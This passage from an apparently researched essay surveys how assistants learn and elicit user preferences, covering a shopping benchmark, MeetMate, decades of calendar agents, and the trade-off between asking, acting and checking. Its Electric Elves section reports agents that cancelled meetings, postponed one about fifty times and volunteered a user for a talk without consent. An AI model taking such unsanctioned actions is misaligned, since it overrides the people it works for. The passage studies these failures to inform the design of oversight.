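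These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the researchers counted any preference a participant typed after seeing the help as a success, even if it was the first thing that came to mind. They also had no comparison group that was asked the same question twice without the help. The study gives good reason to think people want examples and explanations, but weaker reason to think the resulting preferences would still hold after a week of wearing the sweater.

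### When an assistant can search but the shopper cannot choose

The same researchers built a shopping benchmark from real records of clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated shoppers for each. Each shopper's target is the last item a real person bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model playing the shopper picks one of the five, using only the preferences the shopper has formed by then. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

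The researchers tested five models: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Both companies have since released newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it was given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. No model exceeded 56% in the conversation condition in any of the three catalogues.

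Part of this drop comes from having to ask questions. To separate that from the difficulty of helping shoppers form preferences, the researchers also ran a version in which a question was enough to bring out any feature. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in that version and 27.7% in the full one. Its search ability was the same in both, so it lost the extra 29 points because many features in the full version needed more than a question.

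The way the models talked to shoppers may explain why. They asked plenty of questions and showed plenty of examples, but none explained technical features unprompted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. When models showed an example, they tended to describe the features the shopper had already mentioned, so the shopper learned nothing new. When full catalogue entries replaced these descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The shoppers' past ratings did not help either of the two models that received them.

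Shoppers who know too little can also overlook the right item when it is recommended to them. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations for 65% of the clothes shoppers, but only 56% picked it.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often questions fail. The researchers sorted features by comparing each person's past purchases with the catalogue, which made "waterproof" an experience feature and "vegan" a credence feature for all 100 clothes shoppers. Many real people can say immediately whether they need a waterproof coat or avoid leather, and people in the sweater study varied much more.

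The model also leaves out the most troubling part of the gambling results, which is that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students changed their minds about which bet was better depending on how they were asked. A simulated shopper's preferences all come from the target item, so the conversation can make the shopper aware of them but can't change them. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that real people may revise a settled preference, and that their simulated shoppers are easier to work with because they never do.

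### Revising a meeting after seeing the time

Scheduling meetings is a harder test of the theory than shopping for an unfamiliar product, because office workers do it constantly. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies of how people schedule meetings.

In the first study, 64 employees of a large technology company kept a diary of 114 meetings they were arranging. They wrote each request as if to a chat assistant, entered the details into an ordinary calendar tool, and responded to the times it suggested. Their requests were vague, and 57% did not say how long the meeting should last. They expressed 211 further preferences after seeing the suggestions, just over half about the time of day or the day of the week. They also listed facts that their calendars did not show, such as whether a colleague's "meeting" was real or a block of time reserved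 for work.

Lawless and colleagues then built MeetMate, which combines a language model with a constraint solver, a program that searches for the option that best satisfies a list of conditions. The language model turns each remark into a small piece of code that checks whether a proposed time meets the condition. The solver then picks the time t* with the highest score:

t* = argmaxₜ Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(t)

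Here fᵢ(t) is 1 if time t meets condition i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that condition. The language model ranks the conditions partly by how the user phrases them, so "I need to" puts a condition near the top and "if possible" puts it lower. MeetMate sets the weights so that the solver never sacrifices a higher-ranked condition to meet a lower-ranked one. Users can add, drop or reorder conditions after each suggestion, so they do not have to know them all at the start.

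The second study tested the translation into code on preferences from the diaries. With GPT-3 or GPT-4, over 90% of the time slots that the code accepted met the preference. Both models were less accurate at judging whether they had enough information to apply a preference, getting this right about 80% of the time. Turning stated preferences into a schedule was therefore already fairly easy with these models, which are now several generations old.

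In the third study, ten people used MeetMate, running on GPT-3, to schedule meetings at a fictional company. One participant said throughout that they always took the first time when all required attendees were free, but near the end they turned down a late-afternoon slot because they had started work at seven. Another asked for a fifteen-minute break after two hours of meetings, then thought of cases when they wouldn't need it, such as when they only had to listen. A third gave up on meeting the next day so that optional guests could come. Seven of the ten preferred to see several suggestions at once, and one of them said that even imperfect options might point to a compromise.

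Lawless and colleagues conclude that participants constructed their preferences as they went along, but some of their evidence fits equally well with participants already having those preferences. The participant who refused the late slot spoke of something they "subconsciously prioritize", which sounds like a rule they had followed for years without putting it into words. Many of the preferences in the diaries clearly existed beforehand, since a parent who has to collect a child knows this before seeing a suggested time. Giving up the next-day meeting is a better example of construction, because the participant had to decide how much the optional guests mattered compared with the delay. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask about the same trade-off in different ways and see whether the answers changed.

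### Do people already know what they want from a calendar?

Most people know their own working week far better than they know hiking boots, so constructed preferences may matter much less for meetings than for unfamiliar purchases. Slovic gives this objection some support by applying the theory to choices that are important, complex "and perhaps unfamiliar", such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The economists who finally eliminated preference reversals did so partly by giving people practice and feedback, and people get plenty of both from managing their own calendars. *Product Category Familiarity and Preference Construction* (Coupey, Irwin and Payne, 1998) reports three studies in which the effect of how people were asked depended on how familiar they were with the product.

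Some researchers also think that the case for preference construction was overstated from the start. Simonson's *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* accepts that construction often plays an important part, but argues that much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. Simonson also points out that several of the main demonstrations used rather unusual tasks, and pricing a gamble is one of these. A commentary, *The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science*, describes Simonson's alternative as "inherent" preferences, some of them dormant. An assistant could not easily tell a dormant preference from a new one, because the user can't state either until the right option appears.

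*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that preferences can be stable even if people construct them each time they choose. Someone who decides afresh each Friday where to eat, and weighs the same things in the same way, will keep reaching the same answer without having stored it, until their circumstances change, for example because of a new job or a bad knee.

The objection is largely right about routine meetings when the calendar has plenty of free time. If the user likes mornings and three mornings are free, the assistant can use what it knows or ask a simple question. The objection is less convincing when no time satisfies everyone. People may be sure that they like to finish by five and that they want the whole team present, but may never have decided which matters more. Other people's calendars create that conflict, often in a combination the user has not faced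 before. Simonson offers difficulty with trade-offs as a reason to doubt some of the evidence, but in this case that difficulty is the user's problem. Showing two possible times lets the user decide knowing what each would sacrifice, and can also serve as a way to confirm.

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar choices therefore runs through individual tasks as well as between them. Applying the Stanford model to three everyday errands gives roughly this division:

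| Errand | A question is enough | The user needs to see options | The user needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch with Dana | Day, hour, budget | Atmosphere of an unfamiliar restaurant; whether to accept a late slot or a longer walk | Rarely anything, except perhaps how safely a kitchen handles gluten |
| A week in an unfamiliar city | Dates, budget, window or aisle seat | Neighbourhood, style of hotel, how much to fit into a day | Fare conditions, how long a connection is safe |
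| A gift for Dana | Budget, deadline | Most of the choice | Technical features, if Dana has a hobby the user does not share |

Lunch is mostly familiar, and the user already has preferences about many of the details they left out. They construct new preferences when the usual restaurant is full or the only free slot is awkward. Lawless and colleagues name travel planning as another task in which people are unsure of their preferences and change them along the way. How unsure they are probably depends on the trip. A consultant who flies to the same office every Monday can state nearly everything in advance, but a family planning its first holiday in Japan may not know whether it wants to stay in one city or four until it sees what each plan would involve.

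Choosing a gift is probably the task that depends most on seeing options, though none of these researchers studied gifts. Many people start with a budget, a date and no idea what to buy. The user also has to judge the gift by someone else's taste, which the Stanford model does not cover. Looking at ten scarves may help the user decide which one they would like to give, but they can't learn from that whether Dana wears scarves.

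## What three decades of calendar assistants showed

Researchers have built programs to arrange meetings since the early 1990s, and office workers have used several of them for months at a time, so scheduling is the best-documented case of people handing an everyday task to software. Several early systems tried to learn one user's habits, with some success. But a meeting also has to suit people other than the user, and the systems' most embarrassing mistakes involved those people.

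### Learning over the user's shoulder

In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) describe a calendar program that started out knowing almost nothing about its user. They modelled it on a new secretary, who isn't much use at first and gradually takes over more of the work. They expected this to succeed only if each user behaved consistently, because otherwise the program would have nothing to learn. Users also had to differ from one another, because otherwise a programmer could write one set of rules for everyone.

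The program stored each invitation together with what the user did about it. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described each case by 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's day and week. When a new invitation arrived, the program measured its distance from every stored case, giving more weight to features that had predicted this user's responses in the past, and kept the five closest. It then scored each possible response, such as accepting, declining or asking for another time:

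score = Σₛ 1/dₛ

The sum includes only those of the five cases in which the user gave that response, and dₛ is the distance of case s. One very similar case could therefore outweigh two vaguely similar ones. The program predicted the response with the highest score and could show the past cases to explain its prediction.

The program also calculated its confidence in each prediction, which was high when the nearest cases were close and agreed with one another. The user set two thresholds. Above the lower "tell-me" threshold, the program offered a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and could list what it had done in a report. Users could set different thresholds for different actions, and might require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. This was an early way to make an assistant more careful when the stakes were high. Users had to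 choose the thresholds themselves, whereas LookOut, a Microsoft program from the end of the decade, calculated them from estimated benefits and drawbacks.

Kozierok and Maes tested the program on an invented group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, and decided how each would answer several months of invitations. Seven agents learned from these answers. Wrong predictions became much rarer over time and seldom had high confidence. One agent's task was fairly easy, even though its user had complex and unusual preferences, because the user avoided weekly meetings and the agent therefore saw many similar one-off requests.

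The test conditions were favourable because the invented people always answered consistently. Kozierok and Maes expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning. They plotted the predictions but gave no overall accuracy rate.

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University used real calendars to train a program called CAP (Calendar Apprentice). CAP learned from the meetings users entered to predict details such as length, place and day of the week. It offered its predictions as defaults, which the user could accept or overwrite. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) summarises about five user-years of use, during which CAP learned several thousand rules. Its predictions got worse when a new semester began, because users' timetables changed and the old rules no longer fitted. Kozierok and Maes had anticipated this problem, and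 planned to let users tell the agent when their recent behaviour was about to become a poor guide.

CAP never acted alone, so a wrong guess cost the user only a moment's typing.

### The cancelled meeting with the director

Mistakes became more serious when agents could act for their users. At the University of Southern California, the Electric Elves system gave each member of a research group a software agent named Friday. These agents rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found people to give presentations. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2001) report in *Electric Elves* that the system ran around the clock from 1 June 2000 and was connected to users' workstations, fax machines and mobile phones.

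In the first version, each agent learned a decision tree, a branching series of tests, from its user's earlier decisions and used it to determine when to decide alone and when to ask the user. But an agent that asked would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore let the agent act alone if the user did not reply within five minutes.

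*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four mistakes made by calendar assistants. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a five-minute time limit ran out. Another agent postponed one meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

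The agent kept postponing the meeting because it was applying a rule it had learned correctly. Postponing a meeting by five minutes is reasonable when one participant is running late, but the rule didn't account for how annoying the fiftieth postponement would be for everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision tree with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. The agent could now make several choices in sequence instead of choosing once between asking and acting. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and eventually decide alone if waiting longer would do more harm than a likely mistake. Over several months, the new version made many thousands of these decisions.

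Scerri and colleagues found the system's decisions consistently sensible, but two of the three users had helped build it, so the assessment was not independent. They also found that users sometimes wanted a guarantee that the system would leave certain decisions to them. The retrospective *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) drew lessons about privacy, office social norms and when an agent should act alone.

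### Two requests for half past eight

The trouble with the director points to a general weakness in representing preferences as fixed weights that a program adds up to score each option. Suppose a user dislikes meetings before ten. A colleague asks to meet at half past eight on Thursday, and the user suggests the afternoon instead. The following week, the user's manager asks for the same time, and the user accepts. The user still dislikes early meetings, but an assistant that relies on fixed weights can't reproduce both answers.

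Suppose the assistant subtracts 3 points for an early start and 1 point for asking someone to change the time. Accepting the colleague's time scores −3 and asking for the afternoon scores −1, so the assistant correctly asks. But the manager's request gets the same scores, so the assistant asks the manager to change the time too. If the penalty for an early start were less than 1 point, the assistant would accept the manager's time, but it would also accept the colleague's.

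Adding a bonus for meetings with the manager does not help. A bonus of 10 points applies whichever time they meet, so it raises both scores equally and leaves the choice unchanged. The two requests differ in how reluctant the user is to ask for another time, so the assistant needs a weight for the *combination* of asking for a change and dealing with the manager, such as a further penalty of 5 points.

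| Option | Colleague | Manager, with a bonus only | Manager, with a bonus and the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept half past eight | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ask for the afternoon | −1 | 9 | 4 |

Kozierok and Maes's program could have handled this case without such a weight because it compared whole situations, including the importance of the person who called the meeting. But it would first have needed examples of the user accepting inconvenient times from important people. Another way to handle the case is to add combinations of features to the scoring formula.

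### How PTIME weighed seven criteria

PTIME was the calendar component of CALO, a large assistant project at the research institute SRI International. An early version used a weighted sum, which worked well for preferences about days and times when calendars had plenty of free space, but could not represent preferences about participants or how these affected preferences about time. Oh and Smith at Carnegie Mellon also treated scheduling as a compromise between several aims, such as getting a good time and disturbing few existing meetings, in *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences* (2005). Their program first learned simple preferences, such as time of day, and then learned from pairwise comparisons how to judge complex options.

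*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) presents a new model for cases where no schedule satisfies the whole request. In its example, Alice wants to meet Bob and Chris for ninety minutes on Tuesday afternoon, but no time that afternoon works for all three. Some users would prefer to shorten the meeting to an hour, while others, like Alice, would rather move it to the morning.

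To find out what people consider, Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI, and asked them to record their meetings for a week. From this and earlier research, they chose seven criteria:

1. The time windows for the requested meeting
2. Its duration
3. Overlaps, conflicts and the order of meetings
4. Location
5. Participants
6. Changes to the time or length of existing meetings
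7. The preferences of other people in the new and rescheduled meetings

For a possible schedule x, PTIME calculates a score zᵢ = uᵢ(x) for each criterion i, which puts all seven on a common scale. It then combines them:

F(z₁, …, z₇) = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢⱼ(zᵢ ∧ zⱼ)

The first part is a weighted sum, in which aᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the importance of criterion i. The second part adds a term for every pair of criteria, in which zᵢ ∧ zⱼ is the smaller of the two scores and aᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1. If aᵢⱼ is positive, the criteria complement each other, so a schedule earns extra points for doing well on both. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and doing well on one makes the other less valuable.

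This formula is a *second-order Choquet integral*. It has 7 importance weights and 21 pair weights, or 28 in all. A version that allowed interactions among any number of criteria could need 2⁷ = 128 weights, which would make it much harder to learn the weights and to search for good schedules.

To see what the pairs add, suppose Alice has three options: the full ninety minutes at a terrible time, a uselessly short meeting at the perfect time, and a compromise. They score as follows.

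| Option | Time window | Duration | Total when a₁ = a₂ = 0.25 and a₁₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length, terrible time | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Perfect time, too short | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

An ordinary weighted sum could never rank the compromise first. With two weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 0.4. At least one of those weights must be 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme options scores higher. The pair weight lets the model represent someone who wants both a tolerable time and a tolerable length, and places little value on getting only one.

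PTIME gets its first set of weights from the user, who sorts the criteria into four groups by importance. It infers statements such as "overlap matters more than duration" from these groups and converts them into weights by solving a linear optimisation problem. If the statements contradict one another, it relaxes or removes some until the rest are consistent. A user who skips this step starts with equal weights and no interactions between criteria.

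When the user requests a meeting, PTIME searches for schedules with high values of F and shows a selection. High-scoring schedules come first, but the selection also includes some lower-scoring ones of different kinds, because the weights only approximate what the user wants. PTIME briefly explains which parts of the request each option does not meet. The user can reject them all and revise the request, perhaps because the options prompted a new idea.

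The program then learns from the user's choice. Berry and colleagues did not want to interrupt people with questions, so they used only the feedback that users gave by choosing. Each choice implies that the selected schedule should score higher than the ones the user passed over. Although F includes interactions, it is still a weighted sum of 28 quantities: the seven scores and the smaller score in each of the 21 pairs. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, can therefore find weights that rank the chosen schedules above the others. PTIME combines these learned weights with the original ones:

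F′(Z) = α(A·Z) + (1 − α)(W·Z)

Z is the list of 28 quantities, A contains the weights from the user's initial answers, and W contains the weights learned from choices. The number α falls over time, so the user's choices gradually count for more than the initial answers.

### A good model that made no visible difference

Berry and colleagues could not show that asking users for their preferences and learning from them improved the schedules. The preferences people stated at the start correlated only weakly with their "true" ones, and the study did not show that weights based on those statements were better than random weights. The learning method found the right weights in artificial tests, but the researchers had too few users and too little data to tell whether it did so for real people.

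Users were satisfied anyway, and one of the first three schedules was usually acceptable. Berry and colleagues suspect that people may have picked the first acceptable one. If so, a detailed model of preferences adds little for most meetings and would be useful mainly for the few requests where an obvious choice would cause trouble, such as half past eight for the manager.

PTIME had a gap in those cases. The people at SRI said they considered a meeting's importance and their relationship to its host, but PTIME used neither as a separate criterion. The manager's position could affect the score only indirectly, through the criteria for participants and other people's preferences. Berry and colleagues also left out how much a new meeting would disrupt the overall schedule, because including it would have made the search too difficult.

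MeetMate, which Lawless and colleagues described sixteen years later, went back to a weighted sum. A user could reorder its conditions to put the manager's wishes above a late start for one meeting only. The system therefore doesn't have to learn every interaction in advance, but the user has to notice the problem in the suggestion.

### Everyone else's inbox

An assistant that arranges meetings also makes demands on people who never chose to use it. *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents* (Kautz, Selman and colleagues, 1994) describes this problem with visitorbot, a program that arranged a guest's meetings with staff at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Visitorbot announced the visit by email and asked interested people to mark their preferred times, without trying to learn anyone's habits. It then used commercial optimisation software to build a schedule that distinguished "good" times from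 "okay" ones.

Finding a schedule was easy, but getting usable answers was harder because staff had to fill in an emailed form, and small editing errors often made it unreadable to the program. An early version also mishandled bounced messages and automatic holiday replies. Staff other than the host objected to using the visitorbot because it only made their lives harder. They came to prefer it to the old arrangements after Kautz and colleagues replaced the form with buttons.

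Microsoft's Calendar.help, more than twenty years later, let people answer in ordinary sentences. Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues (2017), in *Calendar.help*, describe how a user copied an assistant called Cal into an email, for example one asking Alice to meet next week. Cal checked the user's calendar, sent Alice some possible times, reminded her if she didn't answer, and sent out the invitation once she had chosen. Behind Cal's name was a system with three tiers:

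- **Automatic steps.** Software handled small steps when its confidence was high enough, such as deciding whether an email concerned a new meeting or an existing one.
- **Small human tasks.** If the software wasn't confident, a worker did that one step, such as finding the length of the meeting in an email. The worker saw only the information needed for it.
- **A human expert.** If the worker clicked "I can't answer", or the case did not fit the standard procedure, a worker with scheduling expertise read the whole correspondence and decided what to do next.

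In the trial, the same people staffed both human tiers, and the software did relatively little. Between April and August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company sent Cal 1,894 requests, of which 1,626 (86%) led to a scheduled meeting, although Cranshaw and colleagues give the figure as 82%. The organisers cancelled the other requests. The heaviest user scheduled 180 meetings in about thirteen weeks. Cranshaw and colleagues interpret the continued use as a sign that people found Cal helpful, but 83 of the 178 users made only one request.

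An expert had to step in for 61% of requests. The reasons were as follows, and some requests had more than one.

| Reason for calling in an expert | Share of these cases |
|---|---|
| An invitee sent several replies or an unexpected one | 32% |
| No proposed time suited everyone | 27% |
| An invitee did not reply in time | 26% |
| Other, unknown or unrecorded | 14% |
| A worker could not process an invitee's answer | 8% |
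| Cal could not access the organiser's calendar | 7% |
| A worker could not propose times | 7% |
| A worker could not determine who should attend | 2% |

The three most common reasons the process got stuck all involve the invitees, even though 84% of requests were for meetings between just two people. Difficulty understanding the organiser accounted for few of the cases, but Cal may have misunderstood organisers more often than this suggests, because the table counts only the points where the process got stuck. If Cal had booked half an hour for a meeting that needed a full hour, the mistake would not appear in the table.

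The figures nonetheless suggest that misreading the user may not be the main reason everyday tasks go wrong. An assistant may know exactly what the user wants and still be unable to arrange it, because Alice wants something else or doesn't answer. Fourteen percent of all requests never received a reply. Reminders persuaded some invitees to respond, but one job candidate complained that Cal was too pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over. Invitees also still had to compare Cal's suggestions with their own calendars by hand, much the same burden that Bell Labs staff had objected to.

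A request took an average of about 13 minutes of workers' time, 2.6 minutes if it didn't need an expert and 19.3 if it did. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting. On those figures, the service makes economic sense only if the user's time is worth several times the worker's, or if being spared the chore is worth more to the user than the time saved. The second may well be true, since Cranshaw and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of office workers named scheduling as their most cumbersome task.

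Cranshaw and colleagues also tested simple software for some of the human steps. It correctly identified the length of the meeting in 62% of requests, but the time in only 39%. Language models have since made it much easier to extract these details, though they can't make invitees reply.

Start-ups sold similar assistants in the mid-2010s. Customers of x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) and Clara Labs could copy an assistant into an email and let it arrange the meeting. Bloomberg's 2016 article "The humans hiding behind the chatbots" drew attention to the people involved in such services. According to Cranshaw and colleagues, both companies combined software with human labour, but they and Facebook, which had an assistant called M, shared very little about how their systems worked or how people used them.

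### Who asks, who gives way and what a refusal says

The value of a free hour on a calendar depends on who asks for it. The user may give it gladly to a client, grudgingly to a colleague and not at all to a salesperson. When two people's preferences conflict, one of them has to give way, and the choice shows whose time counts for more. People also draw conclusions from a refusal. A colleague who hears "I don't do mornings" learns something about the user's habits, but a manager may conclude that the user doesn't take the meeting seriously.

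Kozierok and Maes tried to calculate who should give way. When several people were to meet, their agents exchanged two kinds of rating: how much each person liked each possible time, and how important each person considered the others. The convenience of time k was then

convenience(k) = Σᵢ rᵢₖ (Σⱼ qⱼᵢ)

where rᵢₖ is person i's rating of the time, from 0 to 100, and qⱼᵢ is the importance that person j assigns to person i. Everyone's preference therefore counts in proportion to how important the others think they are.

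Suppose a professor has a total importance of 120 and a student has 30. The professor rates nine o'clock at 40 and three o'clock at 70, while the student rates them at 90 and 10. Nine o'clock scores 40 × 120 + 90 × 30 = 7,500, and three o'clock scores 70 × 120 + 10 × 30 = 8,700. They meet at three, although the student strongly prefers nine and the professor only moderately prefers three.

This may be how many offices work, but it is awkward to automate. Each agent has to send another person's agent a number for how much its own user values each colleague, which a tactful secretary would never put in writing. The importance ratings can also be negative, and if someone's total fell below zero, the formula would favour the times they disliked.

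The same program ranked responses to invitations by how positive they were. It treated cancelling or moving an existing meeting to attend the new one as very positive, accepting as moderately positive, asking for another time as moderately negative, and declining as very negative. If the user accepted an invitation that the program had predicted they would decline, it asked whether it had underrated the sender, and raised the sender's importance if the user agreed. But people also accept meetings out of politeness, or decline them because a child is ill, so the program depended on users to give the real reason.

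Using an assistant can itself signal status. Some of Cal's users liked seeming senior enough to have one. Another, whose job was building relationships with peers at other companies, worried about seeming to rank above them and sometimes called Cal a "colleague". Users typically avoided involving Cal when meeting someone senior to them in their own organisation. Choosing a perfect time would not have solved that problem, because the objection was to Cal making the request.

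In a 2008 study by Thomas Erickson and colleagues, which Cranshaw and colleagues cite, all but one of the human administrative assistants said most of their work was related to scheduling. An assistant who works for one person for years can see which meetings that person moves, for whom, and who gets annoyed. Most of what the assistant learns is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which the employer could put into words if asked.

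Calendar.help's experts had the general skills of such an assistant but had not known their users for long. In the first trial, six freelancers worked in shifts for eleven users and used folders, tags and a shared notebook to pass on what they learned. In the later system, experts saw the correspondence about the meeting and an anonymised version of the organiser's calendar. They could write a polite reply to almost anyone but might not know, for example, that a certain person must never be asked to wait.

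An agent that learns from a calendar may miss this too. Suppose the user moves a dentist's appointment to make time to see the director. A secretary who takes the call learns that the director takes priority, but the calendar may show only that the appointment is now on Friday.

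## When a question costs more than a wrong guess

An assistant that doesn't know which meetings its user would move for the director can ask, but answering takes the user time. Someone who delegates a short task like a booking hopes to save a few minutes, so a question that takes two minutes to answer may be worse for them than the mistake it would have prevented.

### Five minutes by hand, four by delegation

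Delegating takes time even when nothing goes wrong, because the user has to explain the task and check the result. In *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), Milewski and Lewis reviewed research on how people delegate to one another to draw lessons for designing software agents. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero use the term *delegation overhead* for the total resources spent negotiating a task, agreeing its terms and verifying the work. They argue that this overhead creates a "complexity floor", below which tasks are so short, certain and unimportant that the overhead can outweigh the benefit of delegating them.

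Suppose a restaurant booking takes five minutes by hand, and a programming job takes eight hours.

| | Booking | Programming job |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it by hand | 5 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Specifying it | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Checking the result | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Most the user can save | 1 minute (20%) | 390 minutes (81%) |
| Success rate at which delegating breaks even | 80% | 19% |
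| The same, if the assistant asks one two-minute question | Delegating never pays | 19% |

The break-even rates assume that the user does the task by hand if the result is unacceptable. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, S the time to specify it, C the time to check it and p the chance of an acceptable result. Delegating saves time if

S + C + (1 − p)H < H, which means p > (S + C)/H

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* bases its advice on the same three factors: how long the task takes by hand, how likely the AI is to succeed, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate the result. If checking takes half an hour, a one-hour task is worth delegating only if the AI is very likely to succeed, but a ten-hour task can justify several hours of work with the AI. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, uses a similar formula. It adds the model's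 running time and an expert's review time, then adds the time an expert needs to do the job multiplied by the model's failure rate.

Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the speed-up, however good the AI becomes. The greatest possible speed-up is the time the task takes by hand divided by this overhead, which gives 1.25 for the booking and 5.3 for the programming job. The GDPval tasks took experts about seven hours on average, and Lijo calculates that review alone limits GPT-5 to a speed-up of 3.6 on them.

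Minutes saved are an imperfect measure of what the user gains. Waiting matters less if the user can do something else meanwhile, as when Gemini waited on hold with two car dealerships. Some people would also happily type for four minutes to avoid five minutes on the telephone. Specifying a task can be useful in itself, too. A reader of the One Useful Thing essay objected that it treats repeated rounds of delegation as mere inefficiency, although explaining an idea often leads people to rethink it.

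The complexity floor also doesn't quite fit lunch with Dana, a short task that is uncertain and sometimes important. Tomašev and colleagues list other features that make delegation harder, including results that are hard to verify, actions that can't be undone and success that depends on taste. They expect highly subjective tasks to need repeated feedback from a person. A short task that depends on taste therefore needs a lot of feedback but leaves little time for it.

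### Saving time by not checking

A user could make the booking worth delegating by skipping the check. Lijo distinguishes a "stopwatch" view, which counts only the time spent on the task, from a "ledger" view, which also counts mistakes that surface later. The paper's title comes from Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

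Lijo's model gives a rule for when to check. It assumes that the chance of missing a mistake falls exponentially the longer someone looks. If κ is the average time needed to find a mistake, R the time to repair it and c its cost if nobody finds it, checking pays only when the assistant's error rate is above

q† = κ/(c − R)

Suppose it takes one minute on average to spot a mistake in a booking and two minutes to repair it, while an unnoticed mistake wastes half an hour at the restaurant. Then q† = 1/(30 − 2), or about 3.6%. If the assistant's error rate q is 10%, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), or about one minute, as in the table above.

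Even with this amount of checking, about 3.6% of bookings go wrong. In the model, a better assistant doesn't reduce this share at first, because a sensible user checks less when there are fewer mistakes. Unnoticed mistakes become rarer only once the assistant is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

### How LookOut chose whether to ask

LookOut, the Microsoft scheduling program, faced a choice between acting and asking each time its user opened an email. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), uses it to show how a program can make this choice by calculation. (In a mixed-initiative interface, user and system can each start, steer or take over a task.)

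LookOut first used a text classifier to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Horvitz's team initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week instead. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help because a modest but correct step saves the user from undoing a more ambitious wrong one.

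To choose between acting and doing nothing, LookOut compared their *expected utilities*, which are the values of the possible results weighted by how likely each result is. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, such as scheduling a meeting. Write A for acting, and ¬ for "not". Then

EU(act) = p·u(A, G) + (1 − p)·u(A, ¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p·u(¬A, G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A, ¬G)

Here u(A, ¬G), for example, is the value of acting when the user doesn't want it. The two expected utilities are equal at a threshold p*. To find it, let B = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and let L = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G), the loss from acting when the user does not. Setting the two expressions equal gives pB = (1 − p)L, so

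p* = L/(L + B)

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above one half. If the harm is three times as large as the good, the threshold is three quarters.

Asking adds a third option, D (for "dialog"):

EU(ask) = p·u(D, G) + (1 − p)·u(D, ¬G)

Asking is usually better than taking an action the user doesn't want, but worse than taking a wanted action without asking. So as the probability p that the user wants the action rises, the best choice typically changes from doing nothing to asking at one threshold, then to acting without asking at a higher one.

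Both thresholds depend on circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying if the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that someone who sets a threshold is implicitly judging utilities. The same applies to the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds in Kozierok and Maes's calendar agent.

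### The same question in two tasks

Suppose p is now the chance that the assistant's best guess about what the user wants is right. The value of each result is the number of minutes it gains or loses compared with doing nothing, which is worth 0.

In the first task, the assistant is considering moving the user's dentist's appointment to make room for lunch. A correct decision to move it gains 10 minutes, and a wrong one loses 15. Asking "Shall I move the dentist?" costs 2 minutes, and if the user says no, the assistant leaves the appointment alone. The expected values are

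- act: 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15
- ask: 10p − 2
- do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 2 > 0, which means p > 0.20. Acting is better than asking when 25p − 15 > 10p − 2, which means p > 13/15, or about 0.87. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between 0.20 and about 0.87.

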